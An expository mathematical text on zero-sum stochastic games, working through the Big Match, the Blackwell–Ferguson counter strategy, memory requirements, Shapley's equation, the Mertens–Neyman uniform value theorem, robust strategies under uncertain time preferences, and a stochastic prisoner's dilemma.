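Suppose player 1 uses the strategy that is optimal for the rate λ, but the true discount rate is μ. If player 2 always chooses R, player 1 earns 1 until the first T and 0 from then on, and the discounted payoff works out at μ/(λ + μ). If player 2 always chooses L, the payoffs are reversed and the total is λ/(λ + μ). Player 2 can do no better than the worse of these for player 1, so the strategy secures

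min(λ, μ)/(λ + μ).

When λ = μ, this is 1/2. A player who prepares for δ = 0.99 secures only 1/11, or about 0.09, if the true discount factor is 0.999 or 0.9. If it is 0.9999, the player secures less than 0.01.

As λ tends to 0, the probability of T in player 1's optimal strategy also tends to 0, so the limiting strategy is to choose B forever. Player 2 can then choose L forever, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0. Player 1 does no better by choosing T with a fixed positive probability p at every stage. Player 2 can choose R forever, and once player 1 chooses T, which happens after 1/p stages on average, the payoff is 0 from then on. Every stationary strategy therefore guarantees player 1 a long-run average of only 0.

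A Markov strategy can let the probability of T fall over time, which looks like a reasonable compromise between these two failures. Flesch and colleagues explain why it does not work. Under a Markov strategy, the probability that player 1 first chooses T at a given stage does not depend on anything player 2 does. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so for every ε > 0 there is a stage s after which they add up to less than ε. Player 2 chooses R up to stage s and L from then on. There are three possible outcomes:

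- Player 1 chooses T by stage s and receives 0 for ever.
- Player 1 chooses T after stage s and receives 1 for ever, which has probability below ε.
- Player 1 never chooses T and receives 0 at every stage after s.

The expected long-run average is therefore below ε. For example, let player 1 choose T at stage t with probability 1/(t + 1)². The game stays open for ever with probability 1/2, and the probability that the first T comes after stage s is 1/(2(s + 1)). If player 2 switches from R to L after stage 49, player 1's expected long-run average is 0.01.

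This reply requires player 2 to change behaviour over time. If player 2 had to use a stationary strategy, choosing L with the same probability y at every stage, player 1 could toss a fair coin once at the start to decide between playing T at once and playing B for ever. The expected payoff would be y/2 + (1 − y)/2 = 1/2 at every stage. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) studies games with this restriction. It also shows that giving player 2 one more action can make the coin toss fail. In one such version of the Big Match, the discounted value is still 1/2, but no Markov strategy comes close to securing it for all small λ.

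### Half the weight falls before absorption

The discounted-optimal strategy chooses T with positive probability λ/(1 + λ) at every stage, so play almost surely reaches 1∗ or 0∗. The long-run average depends only on which of the two it reaches, but the discounted payoff also depends heavily on the payoffs before then.

The game is still open after stage t with probability (1 + λ)^(−t), and stage t has weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1). The expected weight on stages before absorption is therefore

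Σ₍t≥1₎ λ(1 − λ)^(t−1)(1 + λ)^(−t) = (λ/(1 + λ)) · ((1 + λ)/(2λ)) = 1/2.

This is exactly half for every λ, whatever player 2 does. As in the starred game with p = λ, the wait grows in proportion to player 1's horizon.

Sorin and Vigeral (2018), in *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, give a formula that also shows how this half is spread over the game. They measure time by the share of discounted weight already used up, so that the whole game runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the absorption probability per stage, divided by λ, tends to γ. Then in the limit the expected weight spent in the open state up to time t is

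(1 − (1 − t)^(1+γ))/(1 + γ).

In the Big Match γ = 1, so the game is open on average for three quarters of the first half of the weight and one quarter of the second half. In the starred game from the introduction, when both players play optimally, the game absorbs with probability about 2√λ per stage. This is much larger than λ, so γ is infinite and the share of the weight before absorption tends to zero.

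The effect on payoffs is clearest when player 2 always chooses R. For each λ, player 1's optimal strategy then leads almost surely to 0∗, so the long-run average payoff is 0, but the discounted payoff is 1/2, all of it earned before absorption. As λ tends to 0, the probability of each finite history approaches its probability when player 1 always chooses B, which gives a long-run average of 1.

The convergence theorem for fixed strategies still holds. If player 1 keeps the strategy for one particular λ while the true rate μ falls to zero, the payoff μ/(λ + μ) tends to the long-run average of 0. But an optimal player always sets λ = μ, so the measure on plays changes with the discount factor. The averages converge almost surely under each of these measures, yet the discounted payoffs tend to a different number because absorption takes longer as λ falls.

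### The Blackwell–Ferguson strategy

To do well at every small λ with one strategy, player 1 has to react to player 2's choices. Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy uses a counter k, which starts at some whole number K. The counter goes up by 1 each time player 2 chooses R and down by 1 each time they choose L. While the game is open, player 1 chooses T with probability 1/k².

If player 2 has mostly chosen R, player 1 has earned high payoffs and the counter is high, so player 1 rarely risks T. If player 2 chooses L many times, player 1's payoffs stay low but the counter falls, so T becomes likely just when player 2 is choosing the column where T wins. When the counter reaches 1, player 1 chooses T with certainty.

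Here is one run with K = 3.

| Stage | Counter | Probability of T | Player 2 | Player 1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/9 | R | B | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | L | B | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/9 | L | B | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/4 | R | B | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/9 | L | B | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1/4 | L | B | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | L | T | 1∗ |

Player 1 averages 1/3 over the first six stages but receives 1 for ever afterwards. The game lasts this long with probability 10/27. Including the earlier chances of absorption, player 1 reaches 1∗ against this sequence with probability 19/27. Player 2 would have done better to choose R at stage 7, which lowers the probability of 1∗ to 1/3. This is the least that player 1 can expect in the long run when K = 3.

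In general, the strategy secures 1/2 − 1/(2K) in the long run. Renault proves this by induction on the number of stages, and one can write the same argument with a score for each position. While the game is open, player 2 sees player 1 choose only B, so only player 2's own past choices vary in the history. A random strategy of player 2 is therefore a mixture of fixed sequences of L and R, so it is enough to check every such sequence.

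**The score.** Let 1∗ have score 1, let 0∗ have score 0, and let the open game have score 1/2 − 1/(2k) when the counter is at k. For k ≥ 2, the expected score after one more stage is:

- if player 2 chooses R: (1 − 1/k²)(1/2 − 1/(2(k + 1))) = 1/2 − 1/(2k)
- if player 2 chooses L: 1/k² + (1 − 1/k²)(1/2 − 1/(2(k − 1))) = 1/2 − 1/(2k).

In both cases the expected score stays the same. At k = 1 the score is 0 and cannot fall. So whatever player 2 does, the expected score never drops below its starting value of 1/2 − 1/(2K). An open game always scores less than 1/2, and therefore, for every stage t,

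P(play has reached 1∗ by stage t) + ½ P(the game is still open after stage t) ≥ 1/2 − 1/(2K).

**Plays that stay open.** The counter cannot fall below 1 while the game is open, so player 2 has chosen L at most K − 1 more times than R. Each R gives a payoff of 1, so the total payoff over n open stages is at least (n − K + 1)/2. If the game stays open forever, the lower long-run average is therefore at least 1/2.

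**Plays that end** pay a constant 1 or a constant 0 from absorption on, so their long-run average is 1 or 0. The inequality above limits the probability that the average is 0.

Together, the two cases show that the expected lower long-run average is at least 1/2 − 1/(2K). Over n stages, the expected average is at least

1/2 − 1/(2K) − (K − 1)/(2n).

By the mixture formula, the last term becomes (K − 1)λ/2 under discounting, so the discounted payoff is at least

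1/2 − 1/(2K) − (K − 1)λ/2.

The next table compares what the stationary strategy for δ = 0.99 secures with these lower bounds.

| True discount factor | Stationary strategy for δ = 0.99 | Counter starting at 10 | Counter starting at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.500 | at least 0.405 | at least 0.245 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | at least 0.445 | at least 0.465 |
| 0.9999 | 0.010 | at least 0.449 | at least 0.487 |

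A larger K brings player 1's guaranteed payoff closer to 1/2, but only at higher discount factors. For the long-run guarantee to be within ε of 1/2, K has to be at least 1/(2ε). Since player 2 can always hold player 1 to 1/2, the uniform value of the Big Match is 1/2.

### Why past payoffs matter

While the game is open, its future is the same after every history, and player 1 cannot change the payoffs already received, so it may seem strange for player 1 to look at the past at all. Hansen and colleagues point out that the usual advice to ignore sunk costs seems to imply that a Markov strategy should be good enough. Since all Markov strategies fail, it would then seem to follow that no strategy works.

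The advice is right for a player with one known discount factor, who can use a stationary strategy. A player who wants one strategy for many discount factors has to balance them against each other. Neyman explains that when a history is favourable under some of the valuations, player 1 can adjust later play to protect the result under the others. In the Big Match, a surplus of R means that the average payoff so far is above 1/2, so player 1 can accept some stages with payoff 0 and does not need to take a risk soon.

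This works because the average includes the early stages. Suppose instead that only the stages from n³ to n³ + n − 1 counted, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and that player 1 cared about the average within the nth of these windows as n grows. Player 2 could answer the counter strategy by choosing L inside the windows and R everywhere else, so that player 1's many payoffs of 1 would fall between the windows and not count. By stage 1,000, where the tenth window begins, the counter would have risen by 909. The probability of T during that whole window would be less than 1 in 80,000, and it would be even lower in later windows. By waiting until a late enough window to start choosing L, player 2 could keep player 1's expected average in the windows arbitrarily close to 0.

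*The Big Match under translation-invariant charges* (Neyman, 2026) studies such valuations in general. A charge gives a weight to every set of stages, with total weight 1, and is additive for finitely many disjoint sets. It is translation-invariant if moving a set one stage later leaves its weight unchanged. Under any charge, the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to is still 1/2. But Neyman constructs a translation-invariant charge under which player 1 cannot secure any positive amount, even knowing the charge in advance, so the game has no value under that charge. With other charges, the most player 1 can secure can be any number between 0 and 1/2.

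One-player problems with finitely many states and actions do not have this difficulty. Neyman proves that a stationary strategy optimal for all small λ is also optimal under every translation-invariant charge. This holds because its total payoff over any window of stages, however late, is within a fixed constant of the best possible.

### No strategy is exactly optimal

Player 1 can secure a long-run average payoff as close to 1/2 as desired, but no single strategy secures exactly 1/2. Such a strategy would have to choose T with positive probability after some sequence of player 2's choices, since otherwise player 2 could choose L for ever and player 1 would receive 0. Take a shortest such sequence, and let p be the probability of T after it. Suppose player 2 makes these choices, during which player 1 never chooses T, and then chooses R. With probability p, player 1 chooses T and receives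 0 for ever. Otherwise, player 2 chooses between L and R by tossing a fair coin at every later stage, which holds the expected payoff to 1/2. The expected long-run average is then (1 − p)/2, which is less than 1/2.

Flesch and colleagues report that in finite zero-sum games, if a player has an exactly optimal strategy for the long-run average, however complicated, then for every ε > 0 the player also has a stationary strategy that is ε-optimal. In the Big Match, every stationary strategy of player 1 secures only 0, so this theorem also implies that player 1 has no optimal strategy.

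### How much memory player 1 needs

The counter can take a new value at almost every stage, so the number of memory states the Blackwell–Ferguson strategy uses grows in proportion to the number of stages. Later researchers studied how far this number can be reduced. Neither a Markov strategy, which has a clock (it knows the stage number) but no memory, nor a strategy with finite memory but no clock secures anything.

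In *The Big Match in Small Space*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Koucký (2016) reduced the memory to about log log n bits after n stages, with probability close to 1. Their player 1 looks at player 2's choices only at randomly selected stages and uses this sample to decide whether to risk T. They also proved that finitely many memory states are not enough if the memory changes by a deterministic rule, even when the player has a clock.

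Random changes of memory make the difference. In their 2023 paper, Hansen and colleagues showed that a clock and just two memory states are enough to get within any ε > 0 of the value. The strategy divides the game into blocks, whose length grows roughly like the logarithm of the block's number. Within a block of s stages it works as follows:

- Player 1 secretly picks at most one stage at which to risk T. Stage j has probability ε(1 − ε)^(s−j), so late stages are more likely.
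- Player 1 samples each earlier choice of player 2 in the block with probability 1 − (1 − ε)², which is 0.19 for ε = 0.1.
- At the chosen stage, player 1 plays T only if every sampled choice was L.

Player 1 has to remember only whether T is still possible in the current block, not the chosen stage, because the clock lets player 1 produce the same probabilities one stage at a time. If player 2 chooses L much more often than R over many blocks, player 1 will eventually choose T, probably at a good moment. The strategy also needs to look back over only on the order of log n stages.

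It does depend on player 1's memory state being secret, however. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) shows that if player 2 can see that state, no finite number of states secures anything in the Big Match, even with a clock. But a strategy with on the order of log n states is enough, and it does not need a clock. It replaces an exact counter with an approximate one, which moves up or down with only a small probability at each stage. If the memory has to change by a deterministic rule that ignores the stage number, player 1 needs a number of states proportional to n to secure any positive amount.

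The logarithmic bound holds for every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game. It is still an open problem whether finitely many private memory states are always enough in games other than the Big Match.

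## All finite two-player zero-sum games: one strategy for every patient player

In the Big Match, one strategy that reacts to the past guarantees player 1 close to 1/2 at every small discount rate. Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has such a strategy, with the limit of the game's discounted values in place of 1/2. Shapley gave an equation for the discounted values in 1953. Bewley and Kohlberg used it in 1976 to show that these values converge as the players become more patient, and in 1981 Mertens and Neyman built the strategy from the way they converge.

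### Shapley's equation

Suppose both players know what the game will be worth from each state tomorrow. Then they face a one-stage game today, in which player 1 receives λ times the stage payoff plus 1 − λ times the expected value of the next state. Write v(λ, z) for the discounted value from state z, r for player 1's stage payoff, and val for the value of a one-stage game in which player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b. Shapley's equation says that, in every state z,

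v(λ, z) = val [ λ r(z, a, b) + (1 − λ) Σ₍z′₎ q(z′ | z, a, b) v(λ, z′) ].

The equation has exactly one solution, even though the unknown values appear on both sides. Sorin proves this in *Discounted Stochastic Games* by putting a guess for each state's value into the right-hand side, which gives a new guess for each state. If two sets of guesses differ by at most c, the new ones differ by at most (1 − λ)c, because the guesses affect only the future term, which has weight 1 − λ. Repeating the step therefore converges to the same solution from any starting guesses.

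To see that the solution is the value of the game, let player 1 use in each state a mixed action that is optimal in the one-stage game. Then, whatever player 2 does,

E[ λg₍t₎ + (1 − λ) v(λ, z₍t+1₎) | history up to stage t ] ≥ v(λ, z₍t₎).

If we multiply this by (1 − λ)^(t−1), take expectations and add over all t, the values of all states after the first cancel, so the expected discounted payoff is at least v(λ, z₁). The same argument for player 2 gives the opposite bound, so both players have optimal stationary strategies.

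The argument also shows why patient players need more precision. If player 1's mixed actions are within η of optimal in each one-stage game, Sorin's bound on the total loss is η/λ. With η = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 at δ = 0.99 but 1 at δ = 0.999. A bound of 1 is useless if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

### How slowly the value can converge

For the starred game, with rows (0, 1∗) and (1∗, 0∗), Shapley's equation gives the value 1/(1 + √λ). This differs from its limit of 1 by about √λ, so each further decimal place of accuracy requires a discount rate 100 times smaller. In a one-player problem, the value is a ratio of polynomials near λ = 0, so the difference is at most proportional to λ.

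Adding a second state to the starred game slows convergence further. T and L now lead to state 2 instead of leaving the state unchanged. In state 2 every stage payoff is 0, and the moves are as follows.

| State 2 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | stay in state 2 | go to state 1 |
| **B** | go to state 1 | 0∗ |

By Shapley's equation, the value of state 2 is exactly 1 − √λ times the value of state 1. A visit to state 2 thus reduces the value by a fraction √λ, whereas staying in place for one stage in the original game reduces it by only a fraction λ. The value of state 1 is 1/(1 + √(1 − k)), where k = (1 − λ)(1 − √λ), and its distance from 1 is about λ^(1/4).

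| Discount rate λ | Starred game | Version with two states |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.752 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |

If we add a third state that relates to state 2 as state 2 relates to state 1, the exponent halves again, to 1/8. So no single speed of convergence holds for all finite games.

### Why the discounted values converge

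With two players, the optimal probabilities can change with λ, so Blackwell's argument does not extend to this case. Bewley and Kohlberg instead wrote the solution as a list of polynomial conditions whose unknowns are λ, the values v(λ, z) and a pair of optimal stationary strategies. The conditions require that the strategies consist of probabilities, that player 1's strategy secures the value against each column, and that player 2's strategy limits player 1 to the value in each row.

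In the starred game, let x be the probability of T and y the probability of L. The conditions are

- against L: x(1 − λ)v + (1 − x) ≥ v
- against R: x ≥ v
- in row T: y(1 − λ)v + (1 − y) ≤ v
- in row B: y ≤ v.

Eliminating x and y leaves (1 − λ)v² − 2v + 1 = 0, a polynomial relation between v and λ alone. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, eliminating variables from finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities always leaves a description of the same kind, possibly with several cases.

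Near λ = 0, a bounded function of λ with such a description is a power series in λ^(1/M) for some whole number M. For the starred game, M = 2 and the series is 1 − λ^(1/2) + λ − λ^(3/2) + …. The discounted values of every finite game therefore converge, and V(z) denotes their limit from state z. Oliu-Barton later gave another proof of convergence using tools from probability and linear programming.

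The series also rules out endless small oscillations as the value approaches its limit. Renault shows that the slope of the value with respect to λ is at most Cλ^(1/M − 1) in size, for some constant C. This bound has a finite integral from 0, so the value has bounded variation, meaning that the total distance it moves up and down is finite. Convergence alone does not guarantee this, since a function whose swings have sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, … can converge while moving an infinite total distance.

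### From discounted values to long horizons

In an n-stage game, the first stage has weight 1/n and the remaining stages together have weight 1 − 1/n. The n-stage value v₍n₎ is thus what the right-hand side of Shapley's equation gives at λ = 1/n when the guess is v₍n−1₎. The discounted value v(1/n) is what the same right-hand side gives when the guess is v(1/n) itself. Different guesses lead to results that are closer together by a factor of 1 − 1/n, so

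|v₍n₎ − v(1/n)| ≤ (1 − 1/n) |v₍n−1₎ − v(1/n)|,

where the bars denote the largest difference over all states. Let c₍m₎ be the change in the discounted value between λ = 1/m and λ = 1/(m + 1). Multiplying the inequality by n and applying it repeatedly gives

|v₍n₎ − v(1/n)| ≤ (c₁ + 2c₂ + … + (n − 1)c₍n−1₎)/n.

By bounded variation, the changes c₍m₎ have a finite sum. The first N terms contribute at most N/n times that sum, which goes to zero as n grows. The later terms contribute at most c₍N+1₎ + c₍N+2₎ + …, which is small if N is large. So v₍n₎ also converges to V. In the starred game, at n = 100, v₍n₎ is 0.907 and v(1/n) is 0.909.

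The n-stage values can converge in a more complicated way. Renault reports an example by Bewley and Kohlberg in which vₙ behaves like (ln n)/n for large n, so no power series in a fractional power of 1/n describes it.

### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

At this point it was clear what a finite game is worth to players who know a long horizon or a small discount rate. Whether they could secure that amount without knowing it was open for several more years. By Mertens and Neyman's theorem, for every ε > 0 player 1 has a strategy, and there are numbers N and λ₀, such that against every strategy of player 2 and from every first state z:

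- the expected n-stage average is at least V(z) − ε for all n ≥ N;
- the expected discounted payoff is at least V(z) − ε for all λ ≤ λ₀;
- the expected lower long-run average, E[lim inf ḡ₍n₎], is at least V(z) − ε.

Player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most V(z) + ε in the same three ways, with the third using the upper long-run average.

In the theorem, one N works against every strategy of player 2. Mertens and Neyman mention a weaker result that Monash announced independently in 1979, in which N may depend on player 2's strategy. Under that result, for any given horizon, some opponents might still hold player 1 well below V(z).

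The third guarantee is about averages on individual plays. If both players use such strategies, the expected gap between the upper and lower long-run averages is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.005, Markov's inequality gives a probability of at most 0.1 that the average keeps swinging over a range of 0.1 or more. The realised average therefore comes close to settling, but the level may differ from play to play, as it does in games that can end in 0∗ or 1∗.

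Outside the finite case, these criteria can disagree. Mertens, Neyman and Rosenberg (2009), in *Absorbing Games with Compact Action Spaces*, note that some stochastic games have a value for the lower average and a value for the upper average but no uniform value. In others, all three values exist but differ.

### A discount rate that follows the payoffs

Assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. At each stage, player 1 chooses a discount rate λ₍t₎ and plays one stage of an optimal stationary strategy for that rate. The rate depends on a running score s₍t₎, which starts at a large number s₁ and changes by the rule

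s₍t+1₎ = max{ s₁, s₍t₎ + g₍t₎ − v(λ₍t₎, z₍t+1₎) + 4ε }.

The score rises when the stage payoff exceeds the value of the next state and falls when the payoff is more than 4ε below that value, but it never drops below s₁. The rate decreases as the score increases, and Renault relates the two by an integral formula. For a series in λ^(1/M) with M ≥ 2, the power λ₍t₎ = s₍t₎^(−β) also works if β lies between 1 and M/(M − 1).

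Player 1 thus plays more patiently after good payoffs and gives more weight to the near future after bad ones, instead of continuing to wait for rewards that may never come.

In the Big Match the value is 1/2 at every rate, so β = 2 is allowed, and player 1 chooses T with probability 1/(1 + s²). This rule closely resembles the Blackwell–Ferguson counter. In the starred game, the stage payoff is 0 and the value is close to 1 while the game stays open, so the score never leaves s₁ and player 1 plays B with the same small probability at every stage. The general strategy is therefore stationary in this game, where a stationary strategy is enough.

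### Why the strategy works

The proof follows one quantity through the game:

Z₍t₎ = v(λ₍t₎, z₍t₎) − s₍t₎^(1−β)/(β − 1).

Z is the value of the current state minus a small penalty that shrinks as the score rises. The penalty is chosen so that raising the score by one unit raises Z by about s^(−β), the current rate λ₍t₎. Z changes from one stage to the next for three reasons.

- The state changes. By the inequality that follows from Shapley's equation, the value at the old rate falls in expectation by at most λ₍t₎ times the expected surplus, where the surplus is g₍t₎ − v(λ₍t₎, z₍t+1₎).
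- The score changes. It rises by at least the surplus plus 4ε, so the penalty falls by at least λ₍t₎ times that amount, up to an error of ελ₍t₎.
- The rate changes. If s₁ is large enough, this alters the value of the new state by at most ελ₍t₎.

The surplus cancels, and the expected increase in Z, given the history, is at least 4ελ₍t₎ − 2ελ₍t₎ = 2ελ₍t₎. So Z is a submartingale, a process whose expected next value, given the history, is never below its current one.

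The third estimate uses the fractional power series. The slope of the value can be as steep as Cλ^(1/M − 1), so player 1 must change the rate slowly enough to keep the resulting change in value below ελ. The upper limit on β ensures this, while the lower limit keeps the penalty small.

Z is a bounded submartingale, so it converges almost surely to a random limit Z₍∞₎. It gains at least 2ελ₍t₎ in expectation at each stage, so the expected sum of the rates λ₍t₎ is at most 1/ε. The rates therefore tend to 0 almost surely, the penalty vanishes, and the value of the current state also converges to Z₍∞₎. A submartingale does not fall in expectation, so E[Z₍∞₎] is at least Z₁, which is at least V(z₁) − 2ε if s₁ is large. All this holds for any strategy of player 2.

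It remains to connect values with payoffs. Rearranging the rule for the score shows that

g₍t₎ ≥ v(λ₍t₎, z₍t+1₎) + s₍t+1₎ − s₍t₎ − 4ε,

except when the new score is s₁, in which case the right-hand side may be too high by at most 1. When one adds these inequalities over n stages, the scores cancel except for the first and last, and the last is no lower than the first. The average payoff is therefore at least the average value of the states visited, minus 4ε and minus the fraction of stages at which the score returns to s₁ or stays there. Each such stage contributes λ₁ to a sum with expectation at most 1/ε, so their expected number over the whole infinite game is at most 1/(ελ₁).

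On almost every play, the lower long-run average is then at least Z₍∞₎ − 4ε, and its expectation is at least V(z₁) − 6ε. For finite horizons, Renault obtains an expected average of at least V(z₁) − 8ε for all n above a threshold that does not depend on player 2's strategy. The guarantee for discounted payoffs follows from the mixture formula. Starting with a smaller ε makes the errors 6ε and 8ε as small as desired.

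In Mertens and Neyman's 1982 announcement, player 1 keeps each discount rate for a whole block of stages, and the blocks get longer as the rate falls. The central step is again the almost sure convergence of the value along the play.

### Games with infinitely many actions

Mertens and colleagues point out that the proof uses only two properties of the discounted values: bounded variation in λ and the inequality from Shapley's equation. Player 1 can guarantee the limit of any other function of λ and the state that has both properties. They apply this to games with a single non-absorbing state and compact action sets, such as all numbers from 0 to 1. Payoffs in these games need not be polynomials, so Bewley and Kohlberg's argument does not apply. But the function can be a constant just below the limit value in the non-absorbing state, and a constant has zero variation. These games therefore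 have a uniform value, and λ₍t₎ = 1/s₍t₎² is a suitable rule for the rate.

With two non-absorbing states, even the discounted values may fail to converge. Vigeral gave the first example in 2013, and Renault presents a simpler one based on a game by Ziliotto. The payoff is 0 in state A and 1 in state B. In A, player 1 chooses a number α. Play moves to B with probability α, ends in 0∗ with probability α², and otherwise stays in A. In B, player 2 chooses β in the same way, moving to A with probability β and ending in 1∗ with probability β². Each player wants to leave their state quickly, but a larger number makes a permanent loss more likely relative to a successful move. The best choice is close to √λ.

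Player 2 may choose any number from 0 to 1/2, but player 1 may choose only 0 or one of the numbers 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, …. If λ falls to 0 through rates whose square roots are on player 1's list, such as λ = 1/256, the value tends to 1/2. If it falls through rates whose square roots are half of a number on the list, such as λ = 1/1,024, player 1 has to take twice or half the ideal risk, and the value tends to 4/9. Over all rates, the value keeps moving between these two levels as λ falls to 0. Bewley and Kohlberg's theorem does not apply because player 1's list has no finite polynomial description.

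### When the payoff arrives

When both players are patient and play optimally, the discounted payoff accumulates at a nearly constant rate over the game. If we again measure time by the share of discounted weight already used, the fraction t of the game has passed after about −ln(1 − t)/λ stages. Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto (2018), in *Constant payoff in zero-sum stochastic games*, proved that for every ε > 0 and all small enough λ, the expected discounted payoff accumulated up to the fraction t is within ε of tV(z). This holds for every t, every first state z and every pair of optimal strategies. The reference list of *Constant Payoff Property in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with a Finite Horizon* (2024) includes Catoni as a third author of the theorem.

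Both players have to play optimally. If player 2 always chooses R in the Big Match, player 1's optimal discounted strategy still earns 1/2 in total, but in the limit it earns 3/8 in the first half of the game and 1/8 in the second.

Sorin, Venel and Vigeral proved the property for a single decision-maker in 2010, assuming that the values converge uniformly, and conjectured it for two players. Sorin and Vigeral then proved it for games with one non-absorbing state. Such games change state at most once, whereas a general stochastic game can return to the same states repeatedly.

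Oliu-Barton and Ziliotto deal with these returns by using optimal strategies that, like the values, are power series in a fractional power of λ. Under such strategies, a rare transition has probability about cλ^a per stage, for some constants c and a. If a is below 1, the transition happens after a vanishing share of the game, as absorption does in the starred game, where a = 1/2. If a is 1, it happens at a random time during the game, as in the Big Match. If a is above 1, the game is practically over before it happens. This reduces the long game to a random process that moves between groups of states, and they show that payoff accumulates at a constant rate in this process.

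To extend the result to every optimal pair, the proof uses a hypothetical decision-maker who tries to make the value vary as much as possible along an optimal play. The discounted average of this variation tends to 0 as λ does, even when the decision-maker maximises it.

### Players who do not know their own patience

The Mertens–Neyman theorem covers players who know only that they are very patient. In his 2026 paper on robust optimization, Neyman studies imprecise time preferences at any level of patience. He defines a time preference as any sequence of weights w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … that add up to 1, and a player values a stream of payoffs by its weighted average. The distance between two preferences is the largest difference between their weights at any one stage.

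Under this distance, all very patient preferences are close together. The weights in the average over 100 stages and the average over 10,000 stages differ by at most 0.0099 at any stage, although the first average gives no weight to 99% of the stages counted in the second. Adding up the differences over all stages instead gives a distance of 1.98, almost the maximum of 2. It is easy to show that payoffs change little when this sum is small, but Neyman's results require only the largest single difference to be small.

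He proves that in every finite zero-sum game the value is uniformly continuous in the weights, meaning that for every ε there is a distance d such that the values under any two preferences less than d apart differ by at most ε. For patient preferences, this implies Bewley and Kohlberg's result that the n-stage and discounted values have a common limit. It also strengthens Ziliotto's theorem that the value converges whenever the first weight, and hence every weight, tends to 0.

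For every ε > 0, we can assign each preference w a strategy that changes gradually with w and is within ε of optimal for every preference close to w. As w₁ tends to 0, these strategies approach a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all sufficiently patient players.

Allowing the strategies to be only nearly optimal is essential. Suppose a single player chooses once between receiving 1 now and 0 forever after, or 0 now and 1 forever after. The first option is worth w₁ and the second 1 − w₁, so the optimal choice jumps at w₁ = 1/2. Near that point the options are worth almost the same, so a player who accepts a small loss can shift probability gradually from one to the other.

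The proof first adds limiting preferences whose weights sum to less than 1. For example, a player may put half the weight on the first stage and spread the other half evenly over the next n stages. As n grows, the weights tend to 1/2, 0, 0, …, because the second half moves to later and later stages. For a limiting preference with missing weight b, player 1 solves a finite game up to some late stage, counting the state z reached there as worth bV(z), and then switches to a Mertens–Neyman strategy. The same plan works for all preferences close enough to the limiting one.

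Since weights never increase and add up to at most 1, the weight on stage t is at most 1/t. This makes the enlarged set of preferences compact, so finitely many of these plans cover it. To move smoothly between plans, player 1 draws one at random before the game, with probabilities that change gradually with w. If each plan secures the value up to ε, so does a lottery over them.

Neyman also shows that the long-run condition is necessary. In any stochastic game with bounded payoffs, player 1 has such robust strategies if and only if there is a uniform maxmin value, meaning a largest amount that player 1 can secure at all sufficiently long horizons. Solan proved in 2003 that the uniform value changes little when the positive transition probabilities change slightly and the zero ones stay zero. But nobody has established whether a single strategy can be nearly optimal for all sufficiently close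 transition probabilities.

### Robust equilibria

When the players' interests are not directly opposed, each may have a different time preference, and an equilibrium depends on all of these preferences. A strategy profile is a robust ε-equilibrium if it is an ε-equilibrium for every combination of preferences within some small distance, and its payoffs vary by at most ε across those combinations. For games with finitely many states, Neyman proves that robust ε-equilibria exist for every ε if and only if the game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Finitely many profiles are then enough to cover all possible combinations of preferences.

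The result does not provide equilibria that change gradually with the preferences, because the lottery that connects neighbouring strategies in the zero-sum case can fail here. Suppose two people want to meet at one of two places. Both going to the first place is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the second. If each tosses a separate coin to choose a place, they miss each other half the time.

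A shared random signal before the game solves this problem, since both can then follow the same plan. Neyman obtains gradually changing ε-equilibria with such public signals whenever the game has a uniform equilibrium payoff. If a mediator may also send the players private signals during play, such equilibria exist in every finite stochastic game, with any number of players. This relies on Solan and Vieille's 2002 theorem that every finite game has a uniform equilibrium payoff when such a mediator is available.

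## Games whose starting state does not matter: which payoffs patient players can sustain

When players' interests are not directly opposed, a game can have many equilibria with very different payoffs. For repeated games, the folk theorems describe which payoffs patient players can sustain. A payoff vector is feasible if the players can produce it by some way of playing, possibly with a lottery. According to these theorems, the minmax level is almost the only other limit. Any feasible vector that gives each player more than that level is an equilibrium payoff for every δ close enough to one. Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, trace these theorems to work by Aumann and Shapley and by Rubinstein in the 1970s. In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version for discounted games with subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the strategies remain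 an equilibrium after every finite history. This requirement rules out threats that the players would not want to carry out.

With several states, an action also affects which game the players face in the next period. The feasible payoffs may depend on the current state, and a player may deviate to reach a better state.

### A prisoner's dilemma with good and bad times

Suppose two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which every payoff is 1 higher in the high state than in the low state. The next state depends only on how many players cooperate now.

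| | Payoffs in the high state | Payoffs in the low state | Probability that the next state is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 0.9 |
| One defects (defector's payoff first) | 4, 0 | 3, −1 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.2 |

If both players always cooperate, each state after the first is high with probability 0.9, independently of the others. By the law of large numbers, each player's average payoff almost surely converges to 2.9, whichever state the game starts in. The discounted payoff is 3(1 − δ) + 2.9δ from the high state and 2(1 − δ) + 2.9δ from the low state. These differ by 1 − δ, and at δ = 0.99 they are 2.901 and 2.891.

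Now let the players use the trigger rule, so that any defection leads to permanent defection. A defector gains 1 immediately. The next state is then high with probability 1/2, so the expected payoff at the next stage is 0.5, and from then on it is 0.2 per stage. Continued cooperation would have given 2.9 at each of these stages. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

2.9δ ≥ (1 − δ) + 0.5δ(1 − δ) + 0.2δ²,

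which means δ of at least about 0.287. With the high state's payoffs and no change of state, the threshold is 1/3. It is lower here because a defector also makes the low state more likely.

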